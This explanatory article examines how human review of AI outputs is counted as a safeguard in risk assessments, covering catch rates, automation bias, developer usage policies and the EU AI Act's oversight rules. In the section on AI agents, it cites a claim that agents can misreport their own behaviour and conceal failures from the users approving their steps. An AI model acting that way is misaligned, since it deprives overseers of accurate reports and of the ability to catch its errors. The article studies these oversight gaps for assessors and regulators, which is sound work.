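# Human review as a safeguard in AI risk assessments

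## What it means to count human review as a safeguard

Human review means that a person checks an AI system's output or proposed action and can accept, change or reject it. For example, a radiologist reads a scan on which software has marked a suspicious region, or a caseworker checks a computed decision about a benefit before the letter goes out. Lawyers and regulators more often speak of human oversight, a wider term that also covers monitoring a running system and stopping it. Before either idea was applied to AI, psychologists and engineers had spent decades studying people who supervise machines, mostly in aviation and industrial plants.

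In a risk assessment, an organisation sets out what harms a system could cause, how likely and how severe each would be, and what it will do about each one. A measure that the organisation counts as reducing a risk is a mitigation. The residual risk is whatever remains after the mitigations have worked as well as they do in practice, and the decision to put a system into use normally depends on it. An author who lists human review as a mitigation, for example by writing "a clinician checks every result", is therefore making a quantitative claim, even if no number appears, that fewer wrong results will reach patients or that those which do will hurt them less.

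Researchers on oversight mostly accept that standard. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), a paper by computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and psychologists, treats reducing risk as the main purpose of having a person involved. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges oversight by the "reduced likelihood of occurrence and severity of harms". By either account, a reviewer who changes nothing does not reduce the risk.

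Such a reviewer may even do harm. People tend to feel more comfortable with an AI system when a human is involved, as the psychology magazine In-Mind points out in *Human oversight of AI*, so a purely symbolic check can create unwarranted trust. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, warns in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that organisations may also test a system less thoroughly because they expect people to catch its defects. Its example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments in a number of cases. The provider had assumed that oncologists would catch the errors, but many lacked the time, tools or understanding of the system to challenge it.

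### Approval, monitoring and audit

Human review can happen at three points, and the protection differs at each. Under approval, an output has no effect until a person agrees to it. Under live monitoring, the system acts on its own while a person watches and can override it or shut it down. In an audit, a person checks a sample of outputs that have already taken effect.

The usual labels, "in the loop" and "on the loop", cover only some kinds of human review and don't describe audits. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) gives the common usage, in which people in the loop take an active part in the system's operating cycle, while people on the loop supervise and intervene only when necessary.

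Which harms a reviewer can prevent depends on when the review happens. EDPS regards oversight during operation as potentially the most consequential kind, because a person can still step in before the output takes effect. If the review comes later, some of the harm has already happened. For example, if a system picks out people for arrest and search, an officer may well release someone it misidentified, but only after the arrest.

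An audit helps people in later cases, not those whose cases are in the sample. It lets auditors find problems that no single output reveals, such as a slow decline in accuracy or a skew against one group of applicants. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight, in which people look at aggregate data over days or weeks and then retrain the system, redesign it or change how staff use it. An audit can therefore lower the system's future error rate, whereas approval tries to catch individual errors without changing how often the system makes them.

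Organisations can combine these forms of human review, and they almost have to with AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own. In its 2026 governance framework for agents, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) advises requiring human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regularly auditing whether the human oversight still works. Most of the agent's steps then go ahead without approval, so a risk assessment should count approval as a safeguard only for the steps that reach a checkpoint.

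### Counting the errors that get through

For approval, the arithmetic is short:

errors that get through = outputs × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers detect and then either correct or stop. A reviewer who suspects an error but lets the output through has not caught it, and neither has one who replaces a wrong answer with another wrong answer. If a system produces 100 outputs, 10 of them wrong, and reviewers catch 7 of the 10, the catch rate is 70% and 100 × 0.10 × (1 − 0.70) = 3 errors get through. The formula does not include the share of outputs that reviewers looked at, since they can look at all 100 and still catch none of the 10 errors.

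Something else is missing from the formula, namely what reviewers do to the 90 outputs that were right. Every review ends in one of four ways:

| | Reviewer accepts the output | Reviewer changes or rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is wrong** | Error missed | Error caught |
| **Output is correct** | Correct output accepted | Correct output rejected (false rejection) |

Psychologists commonly analyze tables like this one with signal detection theory, which describes how people make yes-or-no decisions on noisy evidence. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply the theory to people who check AI outputs. They separate a reviewer's sensitivity, which is how well the person can detect errors, from response bias, which is how readily the person reports an error given a certain amount of evidence.

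Roughly speaking, a reviewer finds each output more or less suspicious and rejects those above some threshold. Wrong outputs arouse more suspicion on average, but some errors look fine and some correct outputs look odd. A stricter reviewer, who sets a lower threshold, therefore catches more errors but also rejects more correct outputs. To reduce both missed errors and false rejections, the reviewer has to become better at telling correct outputs from wrong ones, for instance through better information or more expertise.

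The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) has a worked example about recognising previously seen faces, and its numbers also apply to human review. One judge recognises 84% of the targets and raises a false alarm on 16% of the other faces. Another recognises 98% and raises a false alarm on 50%. Both judges have the same underlying ability. The standard measure of ability, d′, is the distance between the two overlapping groups in standard deviations. It equals z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve. That is about 1 − (−1) = 2 for the first judge and about 2 − 0 = 2 for the second.

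Of the 100 outputs, the balanced reviewer catches about 8 of the 10 errors and wrongly rejects about 14 of the 90 correct outputs. The strict reviewer catches nearly all 10 errors but wrongly rejects 45 correct outputs. Which reviewer an organisation should prefer depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a miss means an undetected heart defect and a false rejection means listening to the heart again, the strict reviewer may be the better choice. If a false rejection takes a benefit away from someone who is entitled to it, the strict reviewer is probably the wrong choice.

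The override rate alone is a poor measure of how well a reviewer catches errors. It is the share of all outputs that reviewers change or reject, rightly or wrongly. In the example, the balanced reviewer's override rate is about 23%. Someone who rejected 23 outputs at random would have the same rate but would catch only about 2 of the 10 errors.

### Two tests of success

False rejections make it harder to say whether a review step works, because the step can remove some errors and add others. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) proposes counting oversight as successful if it meets either of two conditions. Reviewers and the AI together must do better than the AI alone, or at least as well as the same reviewers doing the same task without seeing the AI's output.

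A system can pass one of these and fail the other, because the AI and the unaided person may not be equally accurate. In-Mind gives the hypothetical example of a diagnostic tool that is right in 90% of cases and doctors who are right in 80%. Suppose the question is yes or no, so that changing a correct answer always makes it wrong, and the doctors review like the balanced judge above. In 100 diagnoses, they miss 1 to 2 of the tool's errors and turn about 14 correct answers into wrong ones. The final diagnoses are about 84% right, which is better than the doctors alone but worse than the AI alone.

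For the same case, the formula gives a drop in missed AI errors from 10 to fewer than 2, but a rise in total wrong diagnoses from 10 to about 16. An assessment that reports only the drop makes human review look like a great success because it leaves out the errors that the reviewers introduced.

The opposite pattern appears when the AI is poor. If the AI is right 50% of the time, doctors alone 80% and the two together 70%, then review has improved on the AI, but patients would be better off without the AI. Schlicker and colleagues saw both patterns in one experiment, as the AI their physicians used went from reliable to faulty.

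Passing only one of the two tests seems too lenient a standard for a risk assessment, since each leaves a different question open. The comparison with the AI alone addresses whether review reduces the system's risk. Anyone replacing a process that people used to carry out also needs to know whether to bring in the system at all, which is why the comparison with unaided people matters. Gaube and colleagues describe a more demanding goal called synergy, in which people step in on the wrong outputs and leave the good ones alone so well that the combination outperforms both the AI and the person. They rank it above error detection, where the overseer has to spot inadequate behaviour and decide whether to override it, and above handover, where a person takes over once the system fails or reaches its limits. These comparisons also depend on how performance is measured. Plain accuracy counts a missed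 heart defect and a needless second listen as one error each, so a review step could lower accuracy and still prevent serious harm. An assessor who wants to rely on that has to state how serious each kind of error is.

### Why the person may not notice

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic statement of an old worry, that it is hard to improve on a good machine. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge was writing about operators in industrial process plants. She observed that engineers install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to make sure that it is working. If a computer decides faster, and on more factors, than a person can follow, the operator cannot check its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable. But if the engineers brought in the computer because human judgement was not good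 enough, it is unclear how much the operator's judgement is worth. Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task".

Bainbridge also had practical reasons for pessimism. Even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Skills also fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent long enough monitoring may no longer be any more skilled than an inexperienced one.

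Her argument has less force where checking is easier than doing. A clerk who compares an AI-drafted summary with a one-page file does not need to be a better writer than the AI, and a doctor who has met the patient may know something the system was never given. Sterz and colleagues cite cases in which operators identified the errors of automated systems. So "impossible" is too strong a verdict on human review in general, though it may be right for a particular task.

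People who are able to check an automated output may rely on it instead, a tendency called automation bias. Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, describes it as over-trusting a system that has performed reliably in the past. This suggests that a system's good record can lead people to stop checking its output.

The bias takes two forms, which the psychologist Linda Skitka calls commission and omission errors in *Automation*, a report on research for NASA. In a commission error, a person acts on wrong advice from an automated aid without checking it, or despite contrary information. In an omission error, a person fails to act on a problem because the aid did not warn of it.

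One of the experiments in the report measured both. Eighty students performed a simulated flight task with 100 events to respond to, some with an automated aid that prompted them and some without. The aid stayed silent on six events, and students who had it missed 2.44 of those on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events the aid gave wrong instructions, and the students followed 3.92 of them on average, although the experimenters had told them that the aid was fallible and the gauges were always accurate. These were undergraduates in a laboratory, so the rates will not transfer to professionals. Students with the aid did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84, but the aid made them worse on the events where it failed, which are the events a safeguard is for.

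Omission errors are easy to overlook when designing a review step. If software screens scans and passes only the suspicious ones to a radiologist, the radiologist never sees the scans in which the software missed a tumour. Each missed tumour is also a wrong output, so it should count in the catch rate. Reviewers could correct every false flag they see and still catch none of the missed tumours.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

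Sterz and colleagues identify four conditions a person must meet before their oversight can reduce risk. They hold that oversight is effective if and only if the person meets all four.

Causal power is the ability to make a difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button to give someone that power. For a tool that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that the admissions officer can disregard the ranking. The paper warns against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace where the person's interventions are ignored by default.

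The person also needs to know enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each possible intervention would lead to. The paper calls this epistemic access, and it does not require complete knowledge.

Self-control means that the person can decide on a course of action and follow through with it. Exhaustion undermines it, as can a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind will wander. EDPS restates the four conditions with "agency" in place of self-control, and ties it to being able to override the system when appropriate. This shifts the emphasis from the reviewer's state of mind to the reviewer's freedom.

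Lastly, the person must have fitting intentions, meaning that they aim to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other people's interests. Some reviewers may fail this condition through bad faith, but conflicts of duty are probably a more common cause. For example, a personnel manager whose job is to invite only the best candidates may be reluctant to correct an unfair ranking if that means inviting people who look weaker on paper. EDPS cites Robodebt, an automated Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, where staff could in theory override the debt notices but management prioritized throughput over accuracy.

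According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three of these conditions together amount to moral responsibility for the outcome. If they are right, an organisation cannot make a reviewer responsible just by naming one: someone without the power to intervene, or without the facts, does not carry moral responsibility for what gets through, whatever the assessment says. (They caution against reading this as a legal definition.)

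The conditions are deliberately vague. Effectiveness comes in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much a given use requires. The conditions therefore don't provide a catch rate for a reviewer who meets all four, but an assessor can use them to reject a claim that human review is a safeguard. For example, a reviewer who cannot stop or correct an output has a catch rate of zero, however observant they are.

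## Finding the claim in a risk assessment and stating it precisely

According to *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper about policing, human review, validation or approval is the most commonly proposed safety mitigation for AI in high-stakes settings. It may appear under the heading "mitigation", or as a line in a supplier's terms of use, a software prompt or a step in a hospital procedure. Wherever it appears, an assessor needs to know who the reviewer is, what the reviewer sees, which errors the reviewer is supposed to catch and how many of those the reviewer can be expected to catch.

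### What AI developers ask of their customers

A business that builds a product on someone else's AI model must accept the developer's usage policy, and can easily copy that policy's wording into its own risk assessment. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November 2026 according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, covers recommendations about individuals in 11 areas, including medicine, credit, employment and public benefits. A qualified person must "meaningfully review" each recommendation before anyone receives it as advice or carries it out as a decision.

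OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers from automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas "without human review". They also forbid tools that give tailored advice that requires a licence, unless a licensed professional has "appropriate involvement".

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Who reviews** | Someone with training or experience in the field, and a licence where the law requires one | A human; for licensed advice, a licensed professional |
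| **What the reviewer sees** | Not specified | Not specified |
| **Which errors** | Anything inaccurate or inappropriate | Not specified |
| **Time allowed** | Not specified | Not specified |
| **Power to reject** | Authority to change the recommendation | Not specified |
| **Catch rate** | None | None |

The gaps cause practical trouble. In *API usage policy*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a developer asked about an older rule against giving tailored medical advice "without review by a qualified professional". The developer's app used the model as a longevity doctor that chatted with users, and the developer wanted to know whether a professional had to review the chat messages. That would mean a doctor reads every reply before the user does, whereas otherwise a doctor might only look over the app once before launch. These are very different safeguards, and "appropriate involvement"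 does not make clear which one OpenAI wants now.

Neither company gives a catch rate, which is understandable because a developer cannot know whom its customers will hire or how busy those people will be. But a customer makes a mistake if it copies the requirement into a risk assessment and treats compliance as evidence that reviewers will catch errors.

Anyone who relies on such a policy should also read its exceptions. Where the law permits, Anthropic does not require review before a customer acts on certain recommendations that are wholly favourable to the individual, such as paying an insurance claim or granting a benefit. That makes sense for a rule meant to protect individuals. But a benefits agency that did only what the policy requires would have nobody checking for payments it should not make, and a claimant who later has to repay the money is worse off too.

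Another exception concerns machines that could injure someone. Anthropic normally requires a qualified person who can watch the equipment and stop it at any time, and limits on things like speed and force that the equipment enforces independently of the model. Neither requirement applies if a qualified person reviews the plan or code before the equipment runs it, although machinery and workplace safety law still applies. Human review then replaces physical limits such as a speed limiter, which works even if nobody notices a faulty line of code, so an assessor who uses the exception especially needs a catch rate.

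In criminal justice, by contrast, Anthropic does not accept human review as a sufficient safeguard. Its general rules prohibit using its models to make or suggest decisions about whom to arrest, charge or release, even with a qualified reviewer.

### Who carries the duty

When a developer tells customers to review outputs, the customers take on the work and often the blame. Anthropic's help page *I'm planning to launch a product using Claude* describes the company's safety features as "not failsafe" and its partners as "a second line of defense". An older Anthropic policy made the customer's business responsible for the accuracy of what it gave consumers. The current policy makes the qualified reviewer responsible, which could mean an individual doctor or loan officer, although the business still has to set up the review.

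Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes terms like these as a way for developers to shift liability to users. Shifting liability does not by itself change how many errors get through. It might make the reviewer more careful, but it might also give the developer less reason to fix errors at their source.

With AI agents, the user has to review actions one at a time. Coding agents, for example, which write and run software for a user, stop to ask for approval as they work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this makes the user an overseer as well, who is supposed to judge whether each step is accurate and safe and to foresee what it could lead to. But the user mostly sees what the agent presents, and agents can misreport their own behaviour and conceal failures. They conclude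 that the burden of oversight falls "almost entirely on users", who have virtually none of the mechanisms they would need to do it well.

A programmer who can read the exact command before approving it can stop it, and will recognise some bad commands at a glance. But a risk assessment cannot infer from the approval prompt alone what share of bad commands users will catch, partly because users who approve prompts all day tend to stop reading them.

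*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) makes a similar complaint about medicine, where the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. In its example, an endocrinologist examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag could lead to unnecessary care. Overriding it means documenting and justifying the decision not to take a biopsy, and the clinician faces liability for a delayed diagnosis if the tool is right. The clinician is free to reject the output, but an assessment that says only that "the clinician makes the final decision" leaves out the extra work and legal risk of doing so.

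Some medical bodies and researchers prefer to divide the duty. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reported that the American Medical Association has issued a brief giving physicians, AI developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities. Under the framework in *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, the vendor may supply documentation and updates, but the hospital keeps responsibility for local oversight and names a clinical owner for each tool. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Clinical Use Guide* (2025) tells clinicians to learn how their tools operate and to follow the oversight arrangements that it assumes their organisation has.

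*Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) uses the term "accountability vacuum" for cases where nobody has clearly assigned these responsibilities or nobody consistently carries them out. Such a vacuum may not show in either party's risk assessment. If the developer's assessment lists the hospital's review of outputs as a safeguard, and the hospital's lists the developer's testing of the tool, each includes a safeguard that the other party may not be providing. An assessor should therefore ask to see the document in which the other party accepts the duty.

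### Staff review in a developer's own reports

AI developers also publish risk reports on their own models, and some of the safeguards in them involve review. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists "PR reviews" under "blocking interventions". (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to shared code.) Software can review code too, so it is unclear from the label whether a person does these reviews. The same report has a section headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment", in which the reviewer is evidently an AI model. An assessor should check that "review" means review by a person before counting it as human review.

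An earlier Anthropic report, on the model Claude Opus 4.6, includes "informal monitoring in the course of ordinary internal usage" among its safeguards. Employees may well notice odd behaviour while they work, but nobody can calculate a catch rate without knowing how much odd behaviour occurred.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a more informative case. A setting had turned off both the blocking of harmful biological content and the logging of flagged messages. Anthropic later used its model Claude Sonnet 5 to check everything people had typed in the affected period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful output from a model. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts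 chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

These figures make the claim much easier to judge than "staff reviewed the transcripts" would. People read 92 transcripts, and the model selected the candidates, so any misuse it failed to flag never reached a person. The random sample was also small. If 34 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts had contained real misuse, a random 30 would still have missed all of them about one time in twenty. Calculating a catch rate would also require knowing how often the model and the staff recognise misuse when it is there.

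### Clinical AI after launch

A claim about human review has to hold once the AI tool is in daily use. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors during development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal way for clinicians to continue overseeing the tool after launch.

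Yesil goes on to write that monitoring after launch was "entirely absent", which does not follow. A hospital may have had a mechanism that the study didn't mention, particularly if the study was about the tool's accuracy. The article also doesn't name the review's authors or journal, so a reader cannot check how they chose the 12 studies or what they counted as formal. Risk assessors should find the review itself before citing the finding.

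*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* explains that a model's behaviour can change without anyone modifying it, for example when the patient population, clinical practice or the hospital's devices change. An assessor should therefore ask for evidence from after launch and not assume that it exists.

Some hospitals could provide it. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a system for medical images in which readers can rate any AI output, and a negative rating opens a fixed questionnaire about the reason. The platform also logs each output with the model version and what the clinician did with the output.

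### Rewriting "all outputs are reviewed by a human"

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that preserve the appearance of control while weakening actual control. The paper recommends testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and organisational protection to judge independently. These conditions describe the reviewer's situation, but a risk assessment also has to connect the reviewer to particular errors and to a result. A testable claim therefore needs seven parts: error type, reviewer, information shown, time allowed, power to reject, expected catch rate, and evidence.

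Suppose the sentence "all outputs are reviewed by a human" comes from a hospital where an AI tool drafts discharge letters. A testable version, with invented figures, might read:

> Before an AI-drafted discharge letter leaves the hospital, a ward pharmacist checks its medication list for missing drugs, wrong drugs and wrong doses. The pharmacist sees the draft next to the patient's prescription chart and has four minutes for each letter. No letter goes out without the pharmacist's approval, and the pharmacist can correct or reject a draft without asking anyone. The hospital expects pharmacists to catch at least 80% of wrong medication lists. In a March test with the same time limit, pharmacists on these wards caught 43 of 50 wrong lists the hospital had placed among practice drafts.

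The hospital has set the expected rate at 80%, a little below the 86% in the test, because 50 wrong lists is a small sample and people may try harder when they know they are being tested. If the tool drafts 1,000 letters a month and gets the medication list wrong in 50, about 10 wrong lists a month will still reach patients at that rate. The original sentence is compatible with any number from zero to 50.

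If the claim leaves out the **error type**, readers will probably apply the 80% to everything in the letter. If another 50 letters contain a wrong follow-up appointment, which the pharmacists don't check, review catches 40 of 100 faulty letters, so the overall catch rate is 40%.

If the claim describes the **reviewer** only as "a human", that could mean a ward clerk, who would notice an empty medication list but would be unlikely to notice a wrong dose. The test result would also no longer apply, because it came from a test of pharmacists.

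The **information shown** to a reviewer limits which errors they can catch. A pharmacist who sees only the draft can spot an implausible dose, but would need the prescription chart to notice that a drug is missing.

**Time** is the easiest part to check, using a staff rota. At four minutes each, 1,000 letters a month take about 67 hours. If the rota provides 25 hours, the pharmacists have only 90 seconds per letter, and the March test is no longer evidence about how they actually review letters.

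*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, the policing paper, makes the more general objection that human review is incoherent for general-purpose AI, because proper oversight takes exactly the time and attention that the AI was supposed to free up. This objection doesn't hold for the hospital. If staff need ten minutes to write a letter by hand, 1,000 letters take about 167 hours, and using the AI still saves about 100 of those hours after review. The objection is much stronger where the AI takes over the analysis, such as deciding what a large file of evidence shows, because a reviewer may have to read the whole file to check the answer. Writing down the time allowed for review shows which situation the organisation is in.

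The other parts of the claim hardly matter if the reviewer lacks the **power to reject**. If the software sends every letter at noon, approved or not, the review can only catch errors in the letters a pharmacist has reached by then. A pharmacist who is reprimanded for each delayed discharge formally has this power but will probably use it less. The organisational protection recommended in the paper on fictional oversight therefore belongs in this part of the claim.

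If the claim includes an **expected catch rate**, later evidence can show that it is false. If the hospital finds that 20 of 50 wrong lists got through, the catch rate was 60% rather than the expected 80%, and the author has to revise the residual risk. The hospital could also set a ceiling on false rejections, say 1% of correct lists, because a pharmacist who wrongly deletes a drug does harm that the catch rate does not measure.

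Lastly, without **evidence** the 80% is a guess. Before launch the author may have only a guess, and should then label it as an assumption and give the date by which the hospital will test it. Ordinary usage logs are not enough for this test, because a log like the one on the imaging platform records which outputs clinicians rejected but does not distinguish the errors they accepted from correct outputs.

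The word "all" needs checking too. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), which draws on 350,000 AI coaching conversations, advises that professionals should know how often people review the conversations, how they select them and what happens when they find a problem. The paper describes clinician review of every message as impractical. Reviewing a sample afterwards might be enough for administrative tasks, as *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* suggests, but checking only a sample catches fewer errors. If the pharmacists checked a random tenth of the discharge letters before they went out, they would see about 5 of the 50 wrong lists and, at the same 80% detection rate, stop about 4.

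## What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires of human oversight

Organisations that sell or use AI in the European Union may be legally required to provide for human oversight, regardless of how many errors they expect it to catch. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a loan, a school place or asylum. The Act divides the work between the provider, who develops a system and places it on the market, and the deployer, who uses it under their own authority.

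The duties in Article 14 start on 2 December 2027 at the earliest. Complying with them does not prove that human review works, because the Act lists things that overseers must be able to do but sets no minimum for how many errors they catch.

### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The first paragraph of *Article 14* (European Commission online copy) requires providers to design high-risk systems, with suitable interfaces, so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use.

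Under the second paragraph, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in normal use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. This applies particularly to risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data quality and accuracy. Oversight is therefore partly meant to address what those requirements do not, and anyone who relies on it in a risk assessment should first find out which risks remain after the other measures are applied.

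Article 14(3) requires oversight to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, a provider could design a benefits tool so that it cannot send a refusal until a caseworker approves it. It could instead instruct the agency to have a second caseworker check each refusal, but the provider's risk assessment would then depend on the agency's staff doing so.

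The fourth paragraph has the most detail. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the people who oversee it are able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance
- remain aware of the possibility of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
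- intervene in the system's operation, or stop it so that it comes to a halt in a safe state

The list in Article 14(4) overlaps with much of the four conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues proposed. Being able to override or stop the system gives overseers causal power, while understanding it and interpreting its output give them epistemic access. Awareness of automation bias may help a little with self-control, but it won't keep an exhausted reviewer attentive. The list doesn't address the fourth condition, the overseers' intentions, so an agency that rewards caseworkers only for speed does not obviously violate Article 14(4).

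The fifth paragraph adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in camera footage with a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

How much the second check helps depends on how often the two people make the same mistakes. Suppose each person recognises 70% of false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of false matches get past both of them. If the same lookalikes deceive both people, nearly 30% get through. Either person can block a match, so the rule also increases false rejections. If each wrongly rejects 10% of correct matches and their mistakes are unrelated, together they reject 19%. The rule doesn't help when the system fails to recognise someone on the watchlist, because there is no match to check.

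The two-person rule has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate. In these areas, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border. An assessment for a police force therefore can't assume that two people will check each match, and its author needs to consult national law.

### The deployer's staff

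Article 14 mainly binds providers, who usually don't employ the overseers. *Article 26* requires deployers to monitor the system and to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". If deployers have reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

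The same article leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. In practice, the deployer decides how many people review outputs and how many cases each person reviews.

The Act's more general duty on AI literacy became weaker in 2026. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, requires them to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but not to guarantee any specific level for any individual. Deployers must still assign competent overseers, and putting all staff through a general AI course does not show that those overseers can spot a particular system's errors.

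### Residual risk and the missing numbers

Under the European Commission's copy of *Article 9*, which covers risk management, the provider must identify risks and take measures until the residual risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system overall. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then mitigate those it cannot eliminate. It must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. So a provider that could fix an error in the software should not leave it for a reviewer to catch.

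None of the three articles sets a required catch rate, limits workload or requires testing of the overseers, though Article 9 requires testing of the AI system. An agency could give one caseworker 600 decisions in an eight-hour day, or 48 seconds for each, without exceeding a numerical limit in these articles. A court might well find that the caseworker lacked the "necessary support", but the articles gave the agency no workload limit to check beforehand.

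There is a reasonable case for leaving such numbers out of a general law, because a catch rate that suits a medical device may make no sense for a tool that sorts job applications. More detail usually goes in a harmonised standard, a technical document that sets out how to meet a law's requirements. Once the EU has published a standard's reference in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider that follows the standard complies with the requirements it covers (a "presumption of conformity").

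The European Commission has requested standards on several subjects, including human oversight, according to its *General FAQ*. It made the request in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*. By late October 2026, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems was available, and it concerns quality management.

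The human oversight standard is still a draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which DIN, the German standards institute, opened to public comment until 7 October 2026. A draft gives no presumption of conformity, and its content may still change. When the final version appears, assessors should check whether it includes a catch rate, a workload limit and a duty to test overseers.

### Whether anyone can enforce awareness

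Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the provision on automation bias is the first in EU law to explicitly mention a cognitive bias. They argue that it will be hard to enforce and doesn't properly address the causes of the bias.

The causes of automation bias include tiredness, workload, the difficulty of the task, training, the social environment, whether people have to answer for the outcome, and the design of the interface. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, while the deployer controls most of the rest. Yet Article 14 places the duty to enable awareness of the bias only on the provider. Laux and Ruschemeier think that deployers have a similar duty, because the "necessary" training and support in Article 26 should include whatever overseers need to be aware of the bias. That is plausible, but Article 26 does not mention automation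 bias, and a deployer could dispute this reading.

Their objection about context therefore seems strong. Their objection about design is narrower, since Article 14 does call for suitable interfaces. But the Act has no rule that makes a system high-risk because its design encourages people to over-rely on it.

A duty about awareness also leads to the wrong remedies. Providers may treat it as a duty to notify and put a paragraph about automation bias in the manual. Halving a reviewer's caseload would probably reduce the bias more, but it wouldn't make the reviewer more aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier also see a risk that providers will encourage overseers to distrust the output, because the Act mentions over-reliance but not under-reliance. That could increase false rejections, which would harm the deployer and the people whose cases it decides.

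Enforcement is difficult because awareness is a state of mind. If a caseworker approves a wrong refusal of benefits, investigators cannot tell from that decision alone whether the caseworker relied on the AI or would have made the same mistake without it. They would need many decisions or an experiment that recreates the working conditions, which Laux and Ruschemeier expect to be too slow and expensive for most legal cases. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts will have to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what overseers were told about the bias and check time stamps for signs of inattention. Some of this evidence should exist, because Article 26 requires deployers to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if the logs are under their control.

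Proving that bias led to a wrong decision also requires knowing the right one. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring tool whose provider counts it as fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The tool picks three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the provider's test, but it would have passed if the tool had picked one more woman. An overseer may reasonably decide that the selection was fair, and EU discrimination law does not bind the overseer to the provider's figure. It is then unclear whether accepting the output was an error.

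The same problem affects any catch rate for unfair outputs. It matters much less for a false face match or a miscalculated benefit, where investigators can usually establish the right answer.

### Reading a performance requirement into the Act

Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this requirement becomes meaningless if nobody assesses whether a provider's warning worked. They therefore reject the argument that a clear warning is enough because the Act requires the provider only to enable awareness.

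Article 9 strengthens the case for a performance requirement. The provider's tests must ensure that the system complies with every requirement in the same section of the Act, which includes Article 14. The provider must test before placing the system on the market, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance. On this reading, a provider has to decide how to measure effective oversight, set a threshold, and show that the system meets it. The obvious metric is the catch rate of people using the system, along with a limit on false rejections.

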